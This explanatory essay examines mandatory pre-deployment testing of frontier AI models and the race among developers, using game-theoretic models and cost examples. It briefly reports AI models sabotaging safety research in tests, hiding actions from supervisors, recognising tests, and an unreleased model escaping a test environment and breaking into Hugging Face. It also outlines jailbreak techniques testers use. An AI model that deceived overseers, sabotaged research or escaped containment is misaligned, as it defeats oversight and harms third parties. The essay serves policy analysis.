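# Mandatory pre-deployment testing and the race among AI developers

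## Frontier model releases and the tests that precede them

Mandatory pre-deployment testing is a form of AI regulation that requires a company to submit a new AI model to a government body or an independent organisation for evaluation before releasing it to the public. Most proposals concern frontier developers, the companies whose models are among the most capable at the time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Supporters argue, among other things, that developers race each other to release models and that safety work (the testing, safeguards, security and model training meant to reduce severe harm from a model) takes time. They say a mandatory test would stop a developer from winning the race by skipping this work.

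### From training run to update

To build a frontier model, a developer starts with a training run, passing an enormous quantity of text, computer code and images through a neural network on many thousands of specialised chips, usually for weeks or months. The run adjusts the network's parameters, or weights, the numbers that determine its output, until the network predicts the material well. The resulting model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. To turn it into a product, the developer trains it on examples of good answers, rewards it for solving mathematics and programming problems, and trains it to refuse dangerous requests.

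Developers can also do safety work before training by removing hazardous material from the data. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) assessed this method on biological AI models in October 2026 and found it effective, though later training could sometimes undo it.

Internal use comes next, often while testing continues. The developer's staff write code and run experiments with the model before anyone outside has access. AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, from April 2026, described this as a growing practice in frontier companies, including for safety research. Internal use carries its own risks and may not lead to a release.

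Releasing a model means making it available outside the company. Most developers offer access through an app or a paid programming interface (API) and keep the weights to themselves. Others release open-weight models, whose published weights anyone can run or alter and the developer cannot take back. A developer can also limit a release to selected users. In spring 2026, Anthropic judged its model Claude Mythos too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) recounts that the company gave it to selected private organisations and, after negotiations with the White House, to the federal government, so that they could prepare their defences.

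Developers keep training a model after its release and issue new versions, sometimes within weeks, and a new version can do things the old one could not. About a month after the launch of Mythos Preview, UK AISI tested a newer version on a simulated attack against an industrial control system. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, the newer version succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, while the earlier one had never succeeded. A test result therefore applies to a particular version, and anyone drafting a testing rule has to decide which updates count as a new model.

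### What a test can examine

Much pre-release testing concerns dangerous capabilities, meaning what a model could do by itself or in the hands of someone who wants to cause harm. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the evaluation group METR, covers the policies of twelve developers. The most common threats in those policies are biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, which is the use of AI models to develop better ones. For biological and chemical weapons, testers mostly look for "uplift", the help a model gives a person beyond what that person could already do. OpenAI's policy, for instance, sets a threshold at the point where a model gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021.

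Cyberattacks are easier to test directly, because a tester can let the model try one on a dummy network. UK AISI built a simulated company network for an exercise called "The Last Ones", in which the model has to get through 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that the newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts.

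Developers often give government testers a copy of a model with its safeguards reduced or switched off, so that refusals do not prevent the testers from finding the limit of its abilities.

To test the safeguards themselves, testers instead need a model with all its protections in place. The tester asks for something the model should refuse, such as a recipe for a nerve agent. When the model refuses, the tester rewords the request, splits it into innocent-looking parts or wraps it in a story, and records how much effort it takes to get an answer. A prompt that gets past the safeguards is called a "jailbreak". UK AISI tried this on publicly available models in April 2024 and found that even basic jailbreaks worked. Defences have improved since, but so have attacks. In February 2026 the institute published an automated method for producing jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

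Some tests measure capability and safeguards together. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with the US government's testing centre. Each question has both harmless and harmful uses. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, and the best answered roughly 67 percent of the questions correctly. The models usually answered even when they had recognised a question as potentially dangerous, which is a greater concern for anyone who relies on refusals.

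A test can also examine what a model does when nobody is asking it to do harm. In *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, Kirk, Souly and colleagues had four Claude models, two of them preview versions, act as research agents inside an AI company. In one set of trials, the models had opportunities to sabotage safety research but were not prompted to do so. In another, the researchers placed each model partway through a sabotage attempt and observed whether it continued. Such results are hard to interpret, partly because a model may recognise that it is being tested.

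### Who does the testing

The developer tests first, and it has the fullest access to the model. Of the twelve companies in METR's survey, nine define capability thresholds, nine commit to holding back a release if their safeguards fall short, and eight commit to halting development under some conditions. Each company writes its own thresholds and commitments, runs or commissions the tests, judges the results and may revise the policy later.

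Third-party evaluators are independent organisations that test a developer's models or review its risk assessments. METR, an American nonprofit, is best known for measuring how long a task an AI model can complete without help, and it put forward the idea of company safety policies in 2023. Apollo Research, founded in London, specialises in testing for deception, such as a model hiding its actions from the people supervising it. Both depend on developers for access to unreleased models.

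The US government's tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. The Biden administration set it up as the US AI Safety Institute after a 2023 executive order. The Trump administration reformed it into CAISI in June 2025 (NIST, 2025) and by October 2026 had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Most documents about its testing use the name CAISI.

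The centre's mandate, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is to make voluntary agreements with developers and to evaluate capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The centre must also assess foreign models and guard American technology against foreign regulation that it considers burdensome.

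UK AISI does similar work with a wider research programme. It says it has a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Besides cyber misuse and safeguards, it studies whether models behave as their developers intend, how people can keep control of models that do not, and how AI might influence people's views. It sits in the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. It does not certify models. techUK (2024), the British technology trade association, told its members when the institute was getting started that it did not intend its evaluations to label models "safe" or "unsafe", and that it would keep the details of its methods confidential to stop anyone gaming them.

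Both bodies also examine models from developers outside their own countries. They jointly assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and reported in July 2026 that it was behind the leading American closed models in cyber capability (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

### How voluntary testing grew

Government testing before release started in Britain. Leading developers agreed to it at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and within months the British institute had tested a frontier model ahead of its release. In April 2024 the British and American institutes agreed to test models jointly. The first American agreements with developers came on 29 August 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum giving the US institute access to major new models before and after release, according to NIST's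 *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The two governments then published joint pre-release evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and of OpenAI's o1 in December. After the change of administration, CAISI renegotiated the existing agreements to fit its new directives, and on 5 May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased state-of-the-art models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. An executive order of June 2026 called for a further voluntary framework. The White House finalised it in August but did not publish it, CBS News reported in September in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

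Access on these terms can disappear quickly. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British testers at UK AISI, which had no right of access. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure first. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) relays a British newspaper's report that the White House dropped the request within about three weeks.

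The United States would probably need new legislation to make these arrangements mandatory. Ball and Frazier reviewed the emergency and national security laws that a president might use to compel testing and found none that fit well. The strongest candidate, the Defense Production Act of 1950, exists mainly to secure supplies for national defence. President Biden used it in the 2023 order to require testing, and President Trump rescinded that order in 2025.

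### Four meanings of "mandatory"

People who call for mandatory testing want different things. The phrase can mean a duty to be tested, a standard to meet, a waiting period or a power to block release, and a rule may contain any of these without the others. If a government test shows that a new model can guide a novice through making a known chemical weapon, what happens next depends on which of the four the law contains.

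If the law requires only testing, the developer meets its obligation by handing the model over. If the government finds a danger, it may publish its findings, but the developer can still release the model the next day. The existing agreements would work roughly this way if a legislature simply made them compulsory.

A standard adds a required result, such as safeguards that can withstand a certain amount of expert effort to break them. It creates a safety floor, the minimum safety work that every developer covered by the rule must do. Coverage usually depends on a developer's revenue, the computing power it uses in training or the capability of its models. In the chemical weapon case, the developer would break the law by releasing the model without better safeguards. But a standard does not by itself require an outside tester. Legislators could let developers certify their own compliance,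 with penalties for false statements.

Under a waiting period, every developer must wait the same fixed time between submitting a model and releasing it. Ball and Frazier propose a voluntary version of two or three weeks. This would give the government time to warn hospitals, election offices and utilities, and to help them repair weaknesses that the model could exploit. The interval is not meant for fixing the model, and the developer could release it afterward regardless of the test results.

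A power to block is legal authority to stop or reverse a release based on test results. With it, an official could keep the hypothetical model off the market until the developer had fixed it. A regulator can have this power even when companies have no duty to submit products in advance. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission does not approve household appliances before they go on sale, but it can order a recall when one proves hazardous. Drug regulation combines all four: a company must run trials, show that the drug is safe and effective, wait for the review, and accept that the regulator may refuse approval.

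### Two questions about the race

A developer that cuts a month of work on safeguards may reach customers a month before a more careful rival. A mandatory test could remove that advantage, but only if the rule covers every serious competitor and the test can distinguish models with good safeguards from those without them. The effect also depends on which of the four elements the rule contains, since a developer that only has to take the test could still release a model that fails it.

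A rule that requires testing only before release could slow the development of more capable models, or it could delay only their release. The tests come late, after the training run and usually after some internal use, so a developer waiting for the results on one model can already be training the next, perhaps with the help of the model under test. But delaying a release also delays the revenue that pays for training runs, and a developer that expects a strict test may change what it builds.

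## What a developer gains by skipping safety work

The argument for a common test assumes that a developer does better by skipping safety work. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the state's law on frontier AI, gives the usual version in *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*. In Bores's example, one company spends six months testing a model for safety, while a competitor spends three, launches first and wins market share. The careful company then cuts testing to three months for its next model, and later to two and then one.

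A developer that skips safety work gains time on its rivals, and for a few months it may have the best product on the market. It also saves staff, computing power and money. A developer with no competitors would still make these savings, but it would have little reason to hurry.

Some safety work takes time but little money, such as waiting two weeks while an outside organisation examines a model. Other work, such as monitoring a model while it runs, uses a lot of computing power. This need not delay a release if the developer can get more chips. If it cannot, the safety checks take chips away from training and cause a delay.

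### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model the time gain mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice*. In their model, several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a certain capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Its score is its capability minus its safety, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, whatever precautions the other teams took.

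A team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. The e stands for "enmity". A team does not mind who wins when e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ. If μ is large, capabilities differ widely, and cutting safety rarely changes who wins because it can add at most 1 to a team's score. If μ is small, a team can overtake almost any other by taking more risk.

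Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can benefit by changing its own choice alone. The simplest case is the one where no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All n teams then choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a small amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. Against this, it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

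s = μ / (e × n),

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. More teams mean less safety, because a team that is unlikely to win is also unlikely to be the one whose cut precautions cause the disaster.

If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take large risks to catch up and strong teams take smaller ones. If every team knows everyone's capability, only the gap between the top two matters. If the leader were very careful, the runner-up could overtake it by being slightly less careful. The leader therefore cuts its own safety level, s, until the runner-up no longer finds overtaking worth the risk. At that point s equals the gap divided by e, so if the top two teams are equally capable, they take no precautions.

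With e at 1 and μ at 2, the formulas give the following probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More competitors usually make the race more dangerous, except when teams know only their own capability and μ is large. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and with more teams the winner is less likely to be weak. Knowing rivals' capabilities usually adds danger too, although at low μ and low enmity the race can be safer when teams know everyone's capability than when they know only their own. Enmity has a large effect. Halving it in the race between five teams that know no one's capability lowers the risk from 60 to 20 percent.

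In all these equilibria the most capable team wins, just as it would if every team took full precautions, so the cuts to safety work cancel out. A team cuts because it would fall behind if it alone did not, but the cutting leaves all the teams worse off.

The result depends on several assumptions, some of which don't match real AI companies. In the model, the first team to finish takes the whole prize. In practice, several companies sell similar AI systems at the same time, and one that releases a month late loses only some sales, so the incentive to skip safety work is weaker. The model also assumes that each team loses everything it could have won if there is a disaster. A company whose AI system helped someone spread a disease would probably pay for only a small part of the harm, which makes the incentive stronger.

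The model also covers only one race, so no team can build a reputation or respond to what a rival did last time. It assumes that every precaution slows a team down, although some safety work, such as training an AI system to follow instructions reliably, also improves the product. Precautions cost the teams no money in the model, so it supports the premise only with respect to the time saved.

### An experiment with paid players

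In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a repeated race, drawing on a model that Han and other colleagues published in 2020. They analysed the choices of 338 players recruited online, 44 percent of whom were South African. Each player played a company competing with one anonymous opponent.

In each round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development without knowing the other's choice. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. If both chose Safe, they earned 1 point each, and if both chose Unsafe, they earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the Safe player 0.6. After the fifth round and each later one, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending. When it ended, the player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and players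 who tied shared the prize.

Unsafe choices carried a risk only for a player who won or tied. That player could suffer a "setback" and lose all earnings from the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the version of the game. The prize was much larger than the points from each round, so even a small lead was valuable. In a nine-round race, a player who chose Unsafe once against an opponent who never did would win the whole prize and face only a 10 percent chance of a setback, even in the most dangerous version.

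From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. Players were no more careful at 90 percent than at 60, although Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted before the experiment that they would be. A player's general appetite for risk, which the researchers measured with a choice of gambles, did not predict Unsafe choices either, though they had expected it to.

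The clearest pattern was that players imitated their opponents. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were roughly twice as high when the opponent had chosen it in the previous round.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, is weaker. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step of lead lowered a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, so players who were behind took more risk than those ahead. But this effect was only just statistically significant in one version of the full analysis and not significant in the other. It disappeared or slightly reversed after a player's own Unsafe choice. Over whole races, winners tended to choose Unsafe more often than losers, as expected when Unsafe is the faster option. The researchers looked for the effects of imitation and position only after their original predictions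 had failed, so a new experiment would have to confirm both.

A game of this kind is weak evidence of how much risk a company would take. The players had a few pounds at stake, the task lasted minutes, and a setback hurt nobody but the player. The experiment also had no comparison group that developed the technology alone, so it cannot show that competition caused the Unsafe choices. It does make one part of Bores's story more believable, which is that people who see a competitor take a risk tend to take it too.

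### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Two leading developers have put a similar response in writing. OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before the company releases any model with "High" capability, meaning it could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous. If another developer releases such a model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI writes, "we could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require".

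OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its safety requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that the rival had done this, judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly and remain more protective than the rival. The last condition limits how far OpenAI can go, but the least careful developer sets that limit. OpenAI also decides for itself whether it has met the conditions. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared.

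OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, but still referred to the April 2025 version in *Path to Astra*, a 1 September post about the safeguards for its model Astra. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union. It has no clause about competitors, but it leaves the *Preparedness Framework* in use.

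Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The company dropped this approach in February 2026. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 separates what the company plans to do whatever others do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" about the recommendations, but it promises to try to stay in line with them when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

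The policy's explanation closely resembles the argument for a common test. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. PC Gamer quoted Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, giving much the same reason, that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI*, the company will no longer pause if it believes it is not ahead of its competitors.

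OpenAI may lower its standard if a rival behaves badly, while Anthropic starts with a smaller set of plans and offers to do more if its rivals also do more. Both companies evidently believe that a developer can lose by being more careful than the others. This is evidence about their expectations, and a company that wants looser commitments has a reason to blame its competitors for them. According to the July 2026 policy, the situation Anthropic fears had not yet arisen.

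### Months of testing, then days

The best-known report of a developer cutting safety work appeared in the Financial Times in April 2025. Chivers (2025) summarised it in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, writing that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. Testers had six months with GPT-4, released in 2023, but only days with o3, which OpenAI was about to release. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, the newspaper's sources said that OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI.

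Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* relays a remark from a person who was testing o3: "We had more thorough safety testing when [the technology] was less important." Another recalled that some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. If that is right, a test of a few days might have missed them.

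The complaints also concerned what OpenAI tested. A tester can find out how much a model could help someone make a biological weapon by training a special version of the model on relevant material and measuring the improvement. According to the newspaper, OpenAI had committed to such tests but had run them only on older, less capable models. A former employee also criticised the company for testing "checkpoints", earlier versions of a model that it then continued to develop.

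OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process faster and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the released models. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

This reply is partly persuasive, because a test that once took people weeks may now run in hours, and the number of days is a poor measure of how much testing took place. But automation helps less with slower kinds of evaluation. OpenAI's own framework distinguishes automated tests from "deep dives", which can include laboratory studies and work with outside experts.

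Most of the critics in the report were anonymous, but METR, an outside evaluator that tested o3 before release, made a related complaint under its own name. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR wrote that it had tested the model "in a relatively short time" and with simple tools, and that it would expect better performance with more effort. METR's statement supports the claim that outside testers had too little time with o3, but it does not establish that OpenAI's own tests were inadequate.

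Other critics say OpenAI has left out a safeguard altogether. Its policy requires protections against a model deceiving or working against its developers once a model with High capability is in heavy internal use. Fortune (2026) reported in July that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly put these protections in place, and that others had made a similar accusation in February. Customers never see these protections, so a developer that omits them is unlikely to lose sales unless something goes wrong.

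### Developers that accepted a cost

Developers have also held back when they could have gone faster. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, giving up general sales of its most capable model. About two months later, on 9 June, it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. The company's announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), describes safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

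The delay may have hurt Anthropic less than it would have hurt a developer with rivals close behind. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in its ability to exploit software flaws. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader far ahead of its rivals can be careful, but it would take more risk if the gap closed.

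The Chinese company Moonshot gave up some capability when it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The model still led other open-weight models on one independent index in early December, as Sebastian Raschka noted in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

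Moonshot gave up little. The previous Kimi model had scored 33 percent on the same test, so the new one was still far better at hacking. Most customers also lose nothing if a model is slightly worse at breaking into computers. Moonshot's choice shows that a developer can take a precaution and remain competitive, at least when the precaution affects an ability that few buyers need.

### Whether customers pay for safety

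If customers preferred safer models, a developer that skipped safety work would lose business rather than gain it. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, accepts that developers may have a profit motive to build safe AI if the market demands it or if they fear costly action by regulators, but he argues that strong competition may distort the balance of costs and benefits. Governments do take such action. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models for almost three weeks, as Lawfare recounts in *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

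Customers have reasons to want some kinds of safety. A business that lets an AI model read its email and make payments will pay to keep the model from leaking confidential data or obeying instructions that an attacker has hidden in a message, because the business itself would suffer the damage.

Safeguards against biological weapons, by contrast, mostly protect people other than the customer. The customer may even find them a nuisance, for example when a model refuses to answer a chemist's legitimate question. Customers can therefore reward a developer for reliability and data security while giving it little reason to prevent the severe harms that most proposals for mandatory testing address.

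Competition could still spread good practice among developers. Anthropic writes that it had hoped its original policy would start a "race to the top", in which companies improved their safeguards because others had done so. Something like this happened with the policies themselves, which at least twelve companies had published by the time of METR's 2025 survey. But publishing a policy costs a company much less than delaying a product, and Anthropic has since dropped the promise in its own policy that would have cost it the most.

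### The size of each gain

OpenAI says its new monitoring software requires about 20 percent more computing power, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The company introduced the software after one of its unreleased models escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The software examines the model's internal activity at every token (a small piece of text that the model processes) and is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes if something looks wrong.

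OpenAI now uses this monitoring whenever it trains its most capable models by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. If the company could not add chips, ten weeks of such training would take about twelve with monitoring. A rival with the same chips that skipped the monitoring would finish about two weeks sooner, or could use the spare capacity to train its model further. A developer that monitored customers' use in the same way would need extra computing power for as long as they used the model, so the saving from skipping this safeguard could grow after release.

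The incident also shows how a developer can lose what it saves by skipping safety work. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, it had underestimated the model's abilities. Afterwards it paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning and put its largest training run on hold. Monitoring might not have prevented the escape, and OpenAI seems to have misjudged the danger rather than knowingly taken a risk to save money. Even so, the pause probably took more time than monitoring that one model would have. A developer deciding whether to skip a safeguard has to weigh the savings against the chance of an accident like this.

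EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) and *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) report that by November OpenAI was saying it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to improve safety and security. The second article, an AI-assisted summary of a post by OpenAI's leaders, reports that the company described the pause as a competitive disadvantage. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI was also arguing for rules that would bind its rivals.

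Skipping safety work could save more time than the two weeks that monitoring might add, but the amount is harder to estimate. The largest reported cut, from six months of testing to a few days, may partly reflect faster tests. Anthropic's delay of about two months is better documented, but the company had an unusual lead in the relevant ability. A gain of weeks is quite plausible and a gain of several months is possible, while the savings in staff and money remain unclear.

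How much a developer earns by saving time on safety work depends on how close its rivals are, so even an exact figure for the time saved would not be enough to work it out. Two more weeks of safety work would erase a two-week lead, but a developer that is seven months ahead would lose only two weeks of sales.

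## How a common test changes that gain

Supporters of a common test argue that it would put careful and careless developers on a level footing. Their argument has four premises:

1. A developer gains time or money by skipping safety work.
2. The rule makes the same demand on every developer it covers.
3. The test reveals skipped work, or the rule removes the lead that skipping buys.
4. No serious rival escapes the rule.

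If all four hold, a developer can't get ahead by skipping safety work, and a careful one doesn't fall behind.

Invented numbers are enough to examine the second and third premises, because whether equal demands and some chance of detection would change a developer's choice is largely a matter of logic. How much developers gain by skipping, how well real tests detect it, and which rivals escape all depend on facts.

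### Two developers with the same choice

Suppose two developers have equally good models and compete for revenue of 100. The first to release earns 60 and the second 40. If they release together, they earn 50 each. Safety work costs 4 and delays the release. A developer that skips it saves the 4 but loses 8 on average through accidents, lawsuits and departing customers. Each developer then earns the following:

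| | Rival does the safety work | Rival skips it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer does the safety work | 50 − 4 = 46 | 40 − 4 = 36 |
| Developer skips it | 60 − 8 = 52 | 50 − 8 = 42 |

A developer earns more by skipping the work, whatever its rival does. It earns 52 instead of 46 against a careful rival, and 42 instead of 36 against a careless one. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both developers skip the work and earn 42 each, although each would earn 46 if both were careful. Neither can bring about that better outcome alone, because if only one developer became careful, its earnings would fall to 36.

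The net gain from skipping is 6 in both columns. The developer gains 10 by releasing earlier and saves 4 on the work, but loses 8 through accidents.

Imposing the same requirement on both developers would not by itself change that gain. Suppose a law requires developers to submit every finished model to a government tester for two weeks, but lets them release it afterwards whatever the result. Both developers lose two weeks, the one that skipped the safety work still releases first, and every number in the table stays the same.

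### What a waiting period removes

Now suppose the law imposes a waiting period as long as the safety work takes, and a developer can do the work while it waits. Both developers release on the same day and each earn 50 in revenue. The one that does the safety work keeps 46 and the one that skips it keeps 42, so doing the work is now more profitable whatever the rival does. This holds even if the test detects nothing, because the waiting period removes the head start a developer would get by skipping the work.

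Whether a waiting period removes a careless developer's lead depends on when it starts. If it starts when the model is submitted, and developers have to finish their safety work first, the careless developer submits earlier and keeps its lead, because the wait delays its release and its rival's by the same amount. To remove the lead, the wait has to start at a point that safety work does not delay, such as the end of the training run. The tester would then have to examine the safeguards near the end of the wait, since the developer would not have built them at the start.

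The waiting period can be somewhat shorter than the safety work. Skipping the work has a net gain of 6, and the lead it produces is worth 10, so the rule only has to remove a little more than 6 of the 10. If the value of a lead grows in proportion to its length, a wait of just over six weeks would be enough to remove the gain from skipping ten weeks of safety work. The rule doesn't remove leads that come from other sources, so a developer that finishes training a month before its rival still releases a month earlier.

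A waiting period does not change how much money a developer saves by skipping the work. Suppose skipping still causes a harm of 8, but only 3 of it falls on the developer and the other 5 falls on people outside the company. With the waiting period in force, a careless developer earns 50 − 3 = 47 and a careful one still earns 46, so skipping is again more profitable. The developers would not even want an agreement to be careful, since they earn 47 each if both skip the work and 46 if neither does. Each developer now skips the work because it saves 4 and bears only 3 of the harm, not because of competition.

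A government could respond by making developers pay for more of the harm or paying for part of the safety work itself. In the example, either measure would work if it shifted the balance by more than 1. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, studies both in a model where one company supplies an AI model to several competing businesses. Higher accident fines and safety subsidies both increase safety work, but fines reduce profits and subsidies cost public money.

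Some harms would hit the careless developer and its rival equally, and these may not deter either one. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two developers of advanced AI that each compare releasing first with releasing second. A global disaster would harm them just as much in either position, so the loss cancels out of the comparison, and even an enormous loss does not make them wait. This result assumes that the risk is the same whether a developer leads or follows. A developer that can lower the risk by being careful itself, as in the example above, still has some reason to do so.

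### A test that sometimes catches the omission

In this case, the developer's own loss is 8 again, and a quick test replaces the waiting period. The test catches skipped work with probability q. A developer that fails has to do the work before releasing its model and also pays a penalty, F.

Suppose the rival is careful. If the test misses the omission, the careless developer earns 52, as before. If the test catches it, the developer does the work after all, releases at the same time as its rival and earns 46 − F. On average it earns

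52(1 − q) + (46 − F)q.

A careful developer earns 46 for certain. Careful work pays better only if 46 is the larger amount, which means that

F > 6(1 − q) / q.

The condition is the same if the rival also skips the work and faces the same test. The penalty must exceed 18 if the test catches a quarter of omissions, 6 if it catches half and 2 if it catches three quarters. A weak test therefore needs a harsh penalty, since 18 is more than a third of what a careful developer earns.

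If a developer that fails the test only has to do the work it skipped, F is zero and skipping can't leave it worse off. It earns 52 if it passes and 46 if it fails, the same as if it had been careful from the start. Even if the test catches nine omissions in ten, a developer that skips earns 46.6 on average. A sensible developer would therefore submit unfinished models and let the tester find the gaps.

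In practice, failing might also delay a developer's release. If the wait for a second test made it release after its rival, it would lose 10 in revenue. Even without a fine, that loss would deter skipping whenever the first test caught more than 37.5 percent of omissions. A slow retest can therefore be an effective penalty, although it also punishes a careful developer that fails by mistake.

Unlike a waiting period, a penalty can offset the money saved as well as the time. But it has to be larger when most of the harm falls on outsiders. If the developer's own loss is 3, it gains 11 from skipping undetected instead of 6. Adding a waiting period removes the 10 that come from the lead and leaves a gain of only 1. The minimum penalties are then as follows, provided that a developer that fails the test can still do the work within the waiting period:

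| Share of omissions the test catches | Own loss 8, test only | Own loss 3, test only | Own loss 3, test and waiting period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 18 | 33 | 3 |
| 50% | 6 | 11 | 1 |
| 75% | 2 | 3.7 | 0.3 |

The two measures work well together. With a waiting period, even the weakest test in the table needs only a small penalty.

A penalty also depends on regulators being willing to impose it. In *Trust AI Regulation?*, Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024) model users, developers and regulators who copy whatever works best for their peers. A developer gains by complying if safety work costs less than the penalty multiplied by both the share of regulators that enforce the rules and the share of users who adopt AI. If safety work costs 4, the penalty is 10 and every user adopts AI, more than 40 percent of regulators would have to enforce the rules.

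In the basic version of this model, regulators receive the same funding whether or not they enforce the rules, and enforcement costs them money, so they stop enforcing. Developers then skip the work, however harsh the official penalty is. Paying regulators for each violation they catch helps, but the incentive fades as more developers comply and violations become rarer. Alalawi and colleagues get better results when users can see a regulator's record and avoid AI systems if the record is poor, as long as enforcement is not too expensive. The failure to enforce is most likely where a government leaves testing to private audit firms, which have their own profits to protect.

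Rivals can also penalize a developer for racing by speeding up when they find out. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can each develop AI at a safe pace or race ahead, and that notice each other's racing only after a delay. By then the racing firm has a lasting lead. Under some conditions, the firms can both hold back only if the delay is short enough, so they can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress before release. Earlier disclosure doesn't guarantee restraint, because racing by both firms remains an equilibrium. A test just before release would do less than this commitment, because it would reveal the racing only after most of the lead had built up.

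### How much risk makes a rule useful

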